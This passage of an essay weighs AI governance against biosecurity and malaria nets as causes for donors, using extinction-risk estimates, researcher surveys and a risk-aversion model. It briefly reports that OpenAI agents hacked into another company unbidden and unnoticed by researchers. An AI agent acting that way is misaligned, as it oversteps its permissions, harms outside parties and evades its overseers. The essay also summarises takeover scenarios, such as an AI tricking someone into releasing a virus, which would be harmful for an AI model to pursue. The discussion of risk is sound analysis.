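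People alive today could also gain a great deal from advanced AI. In slides from November 2025, Jones models a technology that brings very fast growth but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. People who are fairly relaxed about risk would accept a 33 per cent chance of death for the extra income, while more cautious people would accept 2 per cent or less, because extra consumption adds little to their wellbeing. But if AI also halved death rates, even the cautious people would accept a risk of about 25 per cent, because the model treats dying from AI as no worse for them than dying from cancer.

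A longtermist would reject that bargain, because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. In a reply to Alexander, MacAskill warns that people who hear only that AI might kill them may decide it is more likely to make them immortal, and push for faster development. He thinks the present agreement between longtermists and everyone else is fragile, and could break down as more money goes into the field or the evidence changes.

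The argument from people alive today also weakens the later the catastrophe is expected. Over a century, people not yet born will replace those alive today, and the survivors of the present generation will have fewer years left to lose. Discounting further reduces the value of preventing a later catastrophe. If the benefit of Shulman and Thornley's package arrived after 30 years instead of ten, it would be worth about $167 billion at their 7 per cent rate, less than half the package's cost, though at 3 per cent the package would still pass a cost-benefit test. MacAskill worries that if AI progress slows and the near-term danger looks lower, people who joined because they expected to die might do something else, whereas a longtermist would look for the next-best way to protect the future.

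## Why AI, and why governance

The arguments from future generations and from people alive today both support work on anything that could kill billions of people, so someone who accepts them could reasonably choose to track asteroids. To choose AI governance, that person must also believe that AI is among the largest of these dangers, that laws and institutions can reduce the danger, and that one more worker or dollar would still help the field. Many people accept the first of these claims but doubt the other two.

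### Natural and human-made risks

The case for focusing on AI starts with the age of our species. If humanity had faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving all thirty such periods in 300,000 years would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Berger used this calculation in his 2014 memo to argue that the natural dangers people have always lived with are probably small.

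Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, make the argument more exact. If the yearly rate of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They set t at 200,000 years, a cautious estimate of the age of *Homo sapiens*. A yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 would have given us about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, so they all but rule out a risk that high. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given us a 10 per cent chance, so the true risk is probably lower than that. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the yearly risk that gives a 10 per cent chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000, or about 1 in 8,700 per century.

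Nobody can observe the extinction of their own species. Tegmark and Bostrom point out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that all observers will therefore find an unbroken record of survival behind them, however dangerous the universe is. Our own record may reflect luck rather than low risk.

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested how much this could matter. If species like ours died out every thousand years on average, the few that lived long enough to develop science would mostly have developed it very quickly, and their scientists would look back on a record of about a thousand years. Ours is at least two hundred times as long. In their simplest model, where the ability to do science arises by a single chance event, correcting for luck changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The correction becomes large only if science takes a long and nearly fixed time to appear,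 which they find implausible because evolution and culture depend so heavily on accident. *Dispelling the anthropic shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that no correction is needed, because our long survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare, and in his analysis this cancels the bias.

The argument seems sound, but it covers only dangers that our ancestors also faced. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the same 10 per cent standard, that record rules out only a yearly extinction risk above 2.8 per cent, which would add up to 94 per cent over a century. There is hardly any record for AI systems that can act on their own. Low natural risk doesn't show that human-made risk is high, so people who think it is high have to estimate it some other way.

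Many later writers, including Shulman and Thornley, start from Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, which are his personal judgments from 2020.

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI whose aims conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
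| Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Even with an error that large, AI would still rank far above asteroids, but it could fall level with engineered pandemics, or below them if the AI figure were too high and the pandemic figure too low.

### What AI might do

Engineers train a modern AI system on examples and rewards rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can't reliably tell what aims the trained system has. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think the goals a developer trains for won't be the goals that matter once a system can rewrite itself. A system much more capable than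 humans might then treat humans as an obstacle.

Others expect a more gradual loss of control. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit on AI's risks to society, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people hand over more power each time they let AI automate another part of the economy. The same article cites a small example from the summer of 2026, when about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. The researchers running the test did not know about the hack, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The incident shows that agents can hack a company without being told to, but not that they would want to harm anyone.

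Extinction is a much bigger step than the collapse of civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that a collapse would not necessarily end the species, because people live all over the world and some depend very little on modern infrastructure. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares suggests that an AI could make new life forms in an automated laboratory, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that it could trick a person into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, answers that most such attempts would fail because the order of steps, the temperature and many other details have to be exactly right. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable.

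Xing and Khlaaf give good reasons to doubt confident stories about how everyone dies, but their objections have less force against the broader worry. Permanently losing control over our future would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived, and a disaster that killed one person in ten would be reason enough to worry for anyone who cares about people alive today. Khlaaf's demand is also hard to meet for any unprecedented event, including nuclear winter.

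### How likely it is

| Whose estimate | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers | Dec 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
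| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Sept 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Sept 2026 | Extinction within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI | 70% |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had some of them argue with specialists for months, but the two groups' forecasts barely moved closer together. Even the superforecasters ranked AI above nuclear war and engineered pathogens as a cause of extinction.

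The figures for AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed the field since 2016. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 results for its basic question, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts published its newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers collected almost two years earlier. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 authors from six leading venues and about 10 per cent replied. Worried people may have been more likely to reply. But researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less.

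Some critics claimed that only a handful of people in the 2023 survey had answered the extinction questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that there were two types of extinction question, which 97 and 95 per cent of respondents answered. These figures refute that claim, but they don't show what the people who ignored the survey invitation think, or whether people who are good at training neural networks are also good at predicting whether humanity will survive.

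The researchers also disagree widely. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in the latest survey a quarter of them put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Portfolio also reports that when a different study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3 per cent named existential risk. It is a little odd, though not inconsistent, to put a 10 per cent chance on disaster and still worry more about deepfakes day to day.

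Personal estimates from inside the laboratories run higher. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their makers intend. He gave his figure when a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. These people know the newest systems best, but they chose their jobs partly because they already held such views. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks,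 said that a 10 per cent risk within a decade was not unreasonable, and added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

Experts outside the laboratories give similar probabilities, but for much smaller disasters. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 specialists for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the specialists put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent without added safeguards, where catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Many such events would fall well short of a global catastrophe as Bostrom and Ćirković define it.

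For a donor who counts only people alive today, the spread in these numbers matters a lot. Removing a hundredth of the risk would be worth $40 billion if the risk is 10 per cent, but only $1.5 billion if it is the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Either way, AI belongs near the top of the list of catastrophic risks. That is enough for this step of the argument, although deciding how much to spend on AI is harder.

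A low estimate of AI risk doesn't necessarily mean governments can relax. One of Hanania's readers points out that optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will regulate AI before anything terrible happens.

### How soon

AI Impacts also asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 they gave a 50 per cent chance of this happening by 2061, 45 years after the survey. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, to 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and to 2042 in the latest round, 18 years after that survey.

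Measured progress since then has been fast. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. This rose from a few seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to more than ten hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In Coefficient Giving's letter for 2025, Berger writes that he spent most of his career on global health and at first doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He half expected progress to slow each year, but it didn't. He now treats rapid progress as the default, though he notes in a footnote that people reason the same way during a bubble. He also notes that the specialists have lately predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters. That is some reason to lean towards the specialists' view of the risk too, although predicting the speed of progress correctly doesn't mean they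 are right about where it leads.

Other forecasts are slower. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a long-term panel of AI experts, and Portfolio reports that its median member expects far less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. Forecasts also depend on the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every task, the 50 per cent date was 2042, but when it asked about every occupation, the date was 2098. Nobody has a good explanation for a 56-year gap between such similar questions, and it should make people wary of treating any of these dates as a measurement.

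Researchers also disagree about what happens when AI can do AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers about whether each generation of AI would build a better one faster than the last, until humans could no longer control the progress. They were divided on whether this is possible, when it might happen and how dangerous it would be.

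Shorter timelines make the case for working on AI more urgent, especially for people who care mainly about those alive now. They also change which work is worth doing. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 to advise governments on AI may finish after the important decisions have been made when timelines are short. If advanced AI arrives in 2050, the doctorate makes sense, and so does slower work such as building institutions.

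### Why technical research is not enough

The usual argument that AI risk needs governance as well as engineering begins with incentives. If a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it listed, releases a model with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, its shareholders face an expected loss of $15 billion. Expected deaths in the United States alone are 3.3 million, a loss of $23 trillion at $7 million per life, which American agencies use as a low figure. The shareholders' financial loss is less than a thousandth of the harm to everyone else. They would die too, which should make them more careful than this calculation implies, but if companies weighed only financial losses, the market would badly undersupply safety.

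Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends an extra six months on testing may let a less careful rival get ahead. Coxon says that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI told his staff he was open to it. If they meant it, each had a reason to want rules that would bind the other.

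Cari Tuna, whose foundation funds much of the field, told Forbes India that managing the risks needs "coordination across companies and across countries". She compares AI with nuclear power. She thinks early accidents led the United States to regulate the nuclear industry almost out of existence, and that wiser rules beforehand could have prevented the accidents and left more room to build. Opponents of regulation could use the same history to argue that governments overreact and the public loses a useful technology. Both readings seem right, so it matters who writes the rules and when.

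Technical success could even make some dangers worse. If researchers learned to make AI do exactly what its owner wanted, it would be more useful to a would-be dictator, because it would never refuse orders, as soldiers sometimes do. Deciding who may give such orders is a political problem.

Technical work is still necessary. A regulator can't require a safety test that nobody has invented, and inspectors need ways to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do. Governance is needed too, because a safety method won't protect anyone if the companies that need it most decline to use it.

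### What governance work consists of

If a rule required developers to let independent experts test a powerful model before release, someone would have to work out which models count as powerful, and a lawyer would have to write a definition that companies couldn't avoid by splitting a model in two. Economists could estimate what the delay costs and who pays for it. Officials would need staff who can recognize a failed test. Diplomats would have to persuade other countries to adopt something similar, because developers might otherwise move abroad. Campaigners would first have to make legislators care about the subject.

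Few of these jobs require training in machine learning, which is a large part of their appeal to people from other causes, though all require learning something about it. Someone who has spent ten years negotiating drug prices or lobbying for cage-free eggs already knows how to get a reluctant institution to change a rule. 80,000 Hours lists eight AI-focused career paths, including governance and policy, advocacy, and China-related AI safety and governance, as well as technical research, security and hardware.

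Differences in pay strengthen the case for governance. MacAskill (2025) observes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that a technical safety researcher can start on about $1 million a year, including shares, in a high-status job, whereas a public campaigner earns far less and gets a lot more hate. If salaries alone will attract capable people to technical research, altruists may add more in roles that pay too little to attract them, such as public campaigning.

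### MacAskill's wider agenda

MacAskill's essay, which grew out of a memo for leaders of the effective altruism movement, argues that the movement should take on the whole transition to a society with AI at or above human level. He wants it to keep working on global health, animal welfare, AI safety and pandemic prevention, and to add neglected subjects that "AI safety" doesn't usually cover. He thinks people who enter these newer areas would generally do more good than another technical researcher or another person in safety-related governance.

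One of his examples is a small group using AI to seize power. Another is AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally and, if so, what people would owe them. He also lists AI's effect on persuasion and public reasoning, the character developers give their AI systems, and the governance of space. He suggests that about 15 per cent of people in the movement should work mainly outside its established causes for now, with that share rising to 30 per cent or more.

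These subjects are certainly neglected, but it is much less clear whether anyone can make progress on them, and MacAskill concedes that there are few organisations to join. He compares them to AI takeover and biological risk around 2014, and expects most interested people to do something else first and move into the field when it is ready. His confidence that the wider agenda is important also depends on his view of the risks. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is likely will care about little else, because it hardly matters who would govern space if humans are no longer in control. MacAskill says several people with much higher estimates of takeover risk than his still agree with him to some degree.

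He treats his choice of focus as provisional and plans to reconsider it after five years. If AI hasn't surpassed people within ten years, he expects its chance of doing so in any later year to fall a lot, because investment can't keep growing at the present rate.

### Would one more person help?

AI safety is no longer the empty field Berger described in 2014. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimates that the equivalent of about 500 people worked full time on its non-technical side in 2025, up from 100 in 2022, while the technical side grew from 300 to 600. If returns are logarithmic, the next person in governance does about a fifth as much good as in 2022. That drop is small compared with the differences between causes, and 500 people is still very few for a technology on which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

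Headcounts don't show how hard each person is to replace. MATS, the training programme, accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, so a beginner who wins a place mostly displaces somebody almost as good. Experienced people seem scarcer. Berger says that Coefficient Giving competes for staff with companies that pay millions, and in his letter he names talent, along with money, as a main constraint on technical safety research. A diplomat with twenty years' experience may therefore be much harder to replace than a bright graduate.

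The evidence on tractability is mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut their systems down, but the governor vetoed it. A year later the state enacted SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

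Still, these laws did not stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into another company in July 2026. Requiring companies to publish a plan or report a failure helps outsiders learn what went wrong, but it leaves companies to decide how careful to be.

Voluntary promises have done less. In 2023 Altman, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies kept racing. Dario Amodei's appeal in September 2026 was more specific because he also wanted independent outsiders to help evaluate models. Outside evaluators could check whether the companies keep later promises, if the companies give them real access.

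Campaigners can cite public support for regulating or slowing AI, which 83 per cent of Americans favoured in an AI Policy Institute poll reported by NDTV. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. Among AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, 34 per cent preferred slower progress and 34 per cent preferred faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop development at the frontier. These last two surveys asked different questions, so opinion may have changed less than it appears.

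If a governance worker costs $100,000 a year, 500 of them would cost $500 million over a decade. At the break-even price of $4 billion per basis point, they would together have to remove an eighth of a basis point of risk to justify that cost. If the risk from AI is 5 per cent, that is 1/4,000 of it.

Most people who accept a 5 per cent risk will find this easy to believe, so the case for having a field of AI governance looks good even without counting future generations. The 501st person may not meet the same threshold, though, since the first few hundred took the best opportunities. The calculation also assumes that the work does no harm.

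### Could the work backfire?

Some of the earliest money for AI safety went to companies that now lead AI development. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021. Both companies then presented safety as their main concern. People who feared AI also went to work for them, which made the companies more attractive to other idealistic engineers. A critic can say the movement, which set out to make AI safer, helped start two of the world's fastest AI developers.

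A defender might reply that AI would have advanced anyway, and that $30 million is trivial next to current spending. The sum is trivial today, but Tuna says these investments came "before it was obvious that these labs would make money", and early money matters most when few others will provide it. The reply would be more convincing if OpenAI could easily have raised the same sum elsewhere, but it is hard to know whether it could have.

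Another defence is that someone was going to lead AI development anyway, and it is better for the leaders to be people who worry about the danger. They can do safety research on the newest models, and much of what the public knows about the danger comes from insiders such as Hubinger and Coxon. But a careful company is still one more competitor, and it may push the others to hurry. Coxon thinks Anthropic has ended up running the same race despite understanding the stakes. The defence holds only if Anthropic has made its rivals noticeably more careful than they would otherwise have been, and supporters and critics can both point to examples.

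People in governance can fairly say that the objection applies mainly to building AI companies, since writing a rule doesn't add another developer to the race. But governance can also backfire. A law that binds only careful countries could let others take the lead, and warnings about a foreign rival can encourage politicians to speed up. Expensive requirements may protect the largest companies from new competitors. If the 500 workers above had a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, they would have to be capable of moving the risk by five-eighths of a basis point, instead of an eighth, to match a health charity.

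That is still not much to ask if the risk is several per cent. The history of OpenAI most weakens the case for work whose value depends on somebody's good intentions lasting, such as a grant to a friendly company. It matters less for work that remains useful when intentions change, such as establishing a legal right to inspect a model.

### The comparison with biosecurity

Almost every premise so far also supports work on pandemics. Engineered pathogens are a new, human-made danger, so humanity's past survival is no evidence that the risk from them is low. They threaten people in every country, laboratories suffer only part of the harm from an accident, and much of the work is policy. Berger ranked biosecurity first in 2014, but 80,000 Hours now has one career path for preventing pandemics and eight for AI.

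The difference in estimated risk doesn't fully explain this. Ord thought AI three times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe, while in 2025 Coefficient Giving committed 5.4 times as much money to AI as to biosecurity. If the two problems are equally tractable and returns are logarithmic, the next philanthropic dollar would have done about 1.8 times as much good in biosecurity. That is a difference of half a point on the 80,000 Hours scale, which is far too small to show which problem should get the next dollar. Governments also spend billions on biosecurity, and counting that money would reverse the result.

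Biosecurity has a more concrete programme than AI governance. Coefficient Giving supports a plan for better protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that block the spread of disease, detection systems that can spot an unfamiliar pathogen, and rapid development of vaccines and drugs. Engineers can test a respirator this year, whereas AI governance has nothing as easy to check. The respirator would also save lives in an ordinary pandemic, even if nobody ever engineers a worse one.

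AI has a wider reach because it could worsen many other dangers, including biological ones. According to NDTV, Anthropic and Google have both disclosed attempts to use their models to develop biological weapons. This strengthens the case for AI governance, but also for biosecurity, since scenarios in which AI kills everyone often involve a virus, and respirators work regardless of who or what designed the virus. Someone who accepts the general case for preventing catastrophes, but distrusts the estimates of AI risk or doubts that legislation will keep up with AI, has good reason to choose biosecurity instead.

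## How the reasoning differs from the case for fighting poverty

Many effective altruists came to the movement through a thought experiment in the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer imagines walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. Wading in would muddy his clothes, but nearly everyone agrees that he should do it. Singer's explanation is that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He applied this principle to refugees from East Bengal who lacked food, shelter and medical care, arguing that it makes no moral difference that they are far away or that thousands of other people could also help.

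This principle is not limited to poverty and would equally oblige someone to prevent an AI catastrophe if they could do so with little sacrifice. But people find the pond example persuasive partly because the rescuer can see the child, knows she will drown without help, and knows that wading in will save her. A donor to a malaria charity has something close to that assurance, while a donor to AI governance has very little.

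### What it costs to save a life

Singer later founded a non-profit, The Life You Can Save. Its book of the same name follows the pond example with a chapter on how much it costs to save a life. GiveWell has done the most to estimate that cost. It usually starts with academic studies, especially randomised trials, and adjusts their results to fit the places where a charity works. It also gives weight to an organisation's track record and the strength of the evidence, because cost-effectiveness estimates have many limitations (GiveWell, 2017).

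GiveWell has supported the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys insecticide-treated bed nets, for more than 15 years. The evidence for nets is unusually good. GiveWell relies mainly on *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria* (Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler, 2018), a review of 23 randomised trials. According to Giving What We Can, an earlier review found that nets prevented 5.53 deaths for every 1,000 children they protected for a year.

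A charity can't simply multiply that figure by the number of nets it hands out. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2021) notes that most of the trials lasted only six months to two years, and malaria kills more children in some places than in others. GiveWell's December 2024 grant report, *Against Malaria Foundation*, adjusts for deaths that malaria causes indirectly, nets people already own, and other programmes that give the same children preventive drugs or vaccines.

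In August 2026 GiveWell and Coefficient Giving announced the grant of $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where about one child in 12 dies before the age of five. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* gives enough figures to follow the estimate:

1. The money will help to supply 92 million nets, at $3 each.
2. GiveWell thinks 46 million of these would not have reached anyone without the grant, so each extra net costs $6.
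3. It expects the grant to prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every 687 extra nets.
4. Dividing the grant by the deaths gives about $4,100 per life saved.

The last figure makes the nets look slightly better than they should, because the Global Fund, a large international health funder, pays for much of the distribution. But the estimate looks conservative compared with the trials. If each net covers two people for 21 months, and one person in six is under five, then 687 nets protect about 400 young children for a year and prevent one death. That is 2.5 deaths prevented per 1,000 children per year, less than half of what the earlier review found.

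GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* puts the cost of preventing a death at $3,000 to $8,000. That range reflects differences between places and doesn't include the uncertainty about each one. Giving What We Can's *We should’ve done it in 1955* gives an average of about $5,000 for 2022 to 2024, for nets and preventive malaria medicine together.

These estimates of the cost of saving a life have tended to rise. *Some reservations about Singer's child-in-the-pond argument* quotes a warning that Alexander Berger gave in 2012, when GiveWell's figure for AMF was $1,600. He didn't believe a gift of that size would save anywhere near one life. He argued that researchers tend to run trials where conditions are most promising, and that the most extreme estimates are the most likely to be wrong. The figure has since roughly tripled, so Berger was right about the direction,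 though some of the rise may reflect changes in the world.

In 2023, about five GiveWell researchers also spent two weeks looking for mistakes in the case for each of its four top charities. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) gives the staff's rough guess that fixing the problems they found could add $5 million to $40 million in grants and remove a similar amount, out of about $325 million a year. Errors of that size matter to the charities that lose money, but they don't undermine the case for malaria nets.

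### Evidence and feedback

Estimates for bed nets and AI both involve judgement, but those for AI rely on it far more. GiveWell had to judge how many of the 92 million nets were extra, because no trial could measure that. If the right number were 23 million instead of the estimated 46 million, the cost per life saved would double to about $8,200. For AI, there are no trials to start from, so nearly every number has to come from judgement.

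Donors to AMF can also find out later whether the nets worked. Before making the Congo grant, GiveWell checked a recent national survey and found that past campaigns had reduced malaria infections by close to the amount it had predicted. It hired a Congolese firm to interview households and community leaders, who confirmed the records of nets received. GiveWell also learned that nets there wear out in 18 to 24 months, although most countries replace them every three years, so it is paying for campaigns every 24 months in several provinces with high transmission. It calls such reviews lookbacks and discusses them in a podcast (GiveWell 2026). No one can identify which children survived because of a net, but the difference shows up in statistics covering millions of people.

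It is harder to tell whether a programme has helped prevent a catastrophe than whether it has reduced poverty. Suppose a donor thinks a programme is equally likely to have halved the chance of disaster over ten years, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, or to have achieved nothing. If the ten years pass safely, she should raise her confidence that the programme worked from 50 per cent to only 50.3 per cent (0.99 ÷ 1.97). Ten safe years were very likely either way, so she has learned almost nothing about whether to renew the grant.

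People in AI safety do get feedback on whether their organisations are useful. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a safety group, to help analyse the incident. Coefficient Giving had given Redwood $36 million the previous November. Berger told Smith that such expertise clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He is probably right, and a funder should want to know that, but it is far from enough to estimate how much less likely a catastrophe has become.

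### Delivering nets and changing policy

If the Congo campaigns achieve only half of what GiveWell expects, they will still save more than 30,000 people. If a donor instead spends the same $276 million on preventing human extinction, the project needs about one chance in 120,000 of succeeding to save 67,000 lives in expectation among 8 billion people. By that standard it could be an equally good use of money and still save nobody in 119,999 cases out of 120,000.

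The means also differ. The families want the nets, and hardly anyone is trying to stop them from getting them. Distributing nets does require official cooperation, and some of the Congo campaigns depend on the agreement of the national malaria programme, according to Coefficient Giving (2026). A campaign for an AI law, by contrast, has opponents, who may weaken the law or persuade a governor to veto it, as happened to California's SB 1047. If the law passes, a dozen groups can claim credit, and nobody can say how much each deserves.

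These differences separate nets from lobbying more neatly than they separate the two causes, because poverty work also includes many uncertain bets. Coefficient Giving funds research on malaria vaccines, and a vaccine project may fail after ten years of work. As Berger says in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the people these vaccines would help can't vote in American elections and are too poor to influence what drug companies develop. Advocacy for foreign aid is also uncertain. If a $10 million campaign has one chance in ten of restoring $1 billion of aid, it will probably achieve nothing. But if that aid would save a life for every $50,000, the campaign saves 2,000 lives in expectation, at $5,000 each, which is as good as nets.

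GiveWell itself has moved in this direction. Its four top charities received 76 per cent of the money it directed in 2024 (GiveWell 2025), but only 29 per cent in 2025, according to its impact page. The rest includes new programmes, research and policy change, but also the direct delivery of other health goods. Someone who finds certainty boring, or who believes that changing policy does more good than handing out goods, could therefore take large risks while still working to reduce poverty.

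Coefficient Giving's leaders disagree about whether lower risk makes a grant more valuable in itself. Berger sees GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a modestly valuable extra form of worldview diversification, alongside the riskier grants his own staff make. According to Coefficient Giving, Otis Reid, who runs the health and wellbeing side, thinks the funding bar already accounts for these advantages. If Reid is right, a dollar spent on work with predictable results is worth no more than a dollar spent on riskier work with the same expected results. Many donors would side with Berger, and their attitude to risk can determine which cause they support.

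### Three kinds of caution

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, by Laura Duffy, begins with a choice between saving 10 people with 99 per cent certainty and taking a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,200. The gamble saves 12 people in expectation and the safer option 9.9. Someone who still prefers the safer option may dislike the idea of making no difference. Another kind of caution, ambiguity aversion, is a reluctance to act when the probabilities are in doubt. A third is wanting above all to avoid the worst states of the world, such as human extinction.

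Duffy modelled what each attitude implies for a small donation. In her table, a score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000, a score of 1 means at least 10, and a negative score means the donation is worse than doing nothing. Without adjustment for risk, a unit is about a year of healthy life. Units can differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | No risk aversion | Averse to making no difference | Averse to ambiguity | Averse to the worst outcomes |
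|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky catastrophe project, long effects | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Safer catastrophe project, long effects | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky catastrophe project, shorter effects | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Safer catastrophe project, shorter effects | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Long" effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years, and "shorter" ones last 100 to 1,000. The second column uses moderate aversion, and the third uses the higher of two levels. The risky catastrophe projects do more good on average, but they are less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire.

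AMF has the lowest score in the first column, and its score is the same in every other column. A donor who maximises expected value would therefore rank it last, but even a mild aversion to making no difference would lead a donor to rank it above every catastrophe project. For example, an expected-value maximiser would give up saving 10 people for certain in exchange for a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. On Duffy's model, someone who would require at least a 3 per cent chance should not fund any of the four catastrophe projects.

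Ambiguity aversion is more selective. It rules out the risky catastrophe projects but leaves the safer ones well ahead of nets, because the safer projects probably help and seldom do harm. A donor who is averse to ambiguity therefore has a reason to question particular grants closely, but not to avoid the whole cause. A donor who most wants to avoid the worst outcomes gives extinction more weight than its probability alone would, which favors work on catastrophic risk. If that donor is also strongly averse to ambiguity, the risky catastrophe projects become worse than doing nothing, but the safer ones still score at least as high as nets. Caution alone therefore doesn't justify continuing to fund poverty work, because its implications depend on what the donor is cautious about.

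The same attitudes also affect how anti-poverty projects compare with one another. Duffy includes a campaign for road safety laws that has about a 24 per cent chance of success and does roughly as much good in expectation as AMF. A low-to-moderate aversion to making no difference cuts the campaign's value by at least half.

Many of the inputs are guesses, and the negative scores depend heavily on one of them, the probability that the catastrophe projects backfire. Rethink Priorities calls its own companion model, built in 2023, inadequate for definitive comparisons. Duffy's report also leaves out diminishing returns. The model behind the organisation's 2026 fund accounts for them by allocating an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million and lowering a project's score as it receives money. It also combines eight attitudes to risk with several moral views.

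The commenter Nick Laing worried that the researchers leaned towards animals and catastrophic risk, which matters because their model involves perhaps hundreds of subjective choices. Marcus Davis, the head of Rethink Priorities, answered that the project's leader had started in global health research, and that critics can inspect the published assumptions and object to specific ones. Both points seem fair. Publishing assumptions makes them easier to challenge, but most donors will never examine them.

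### One donor among many

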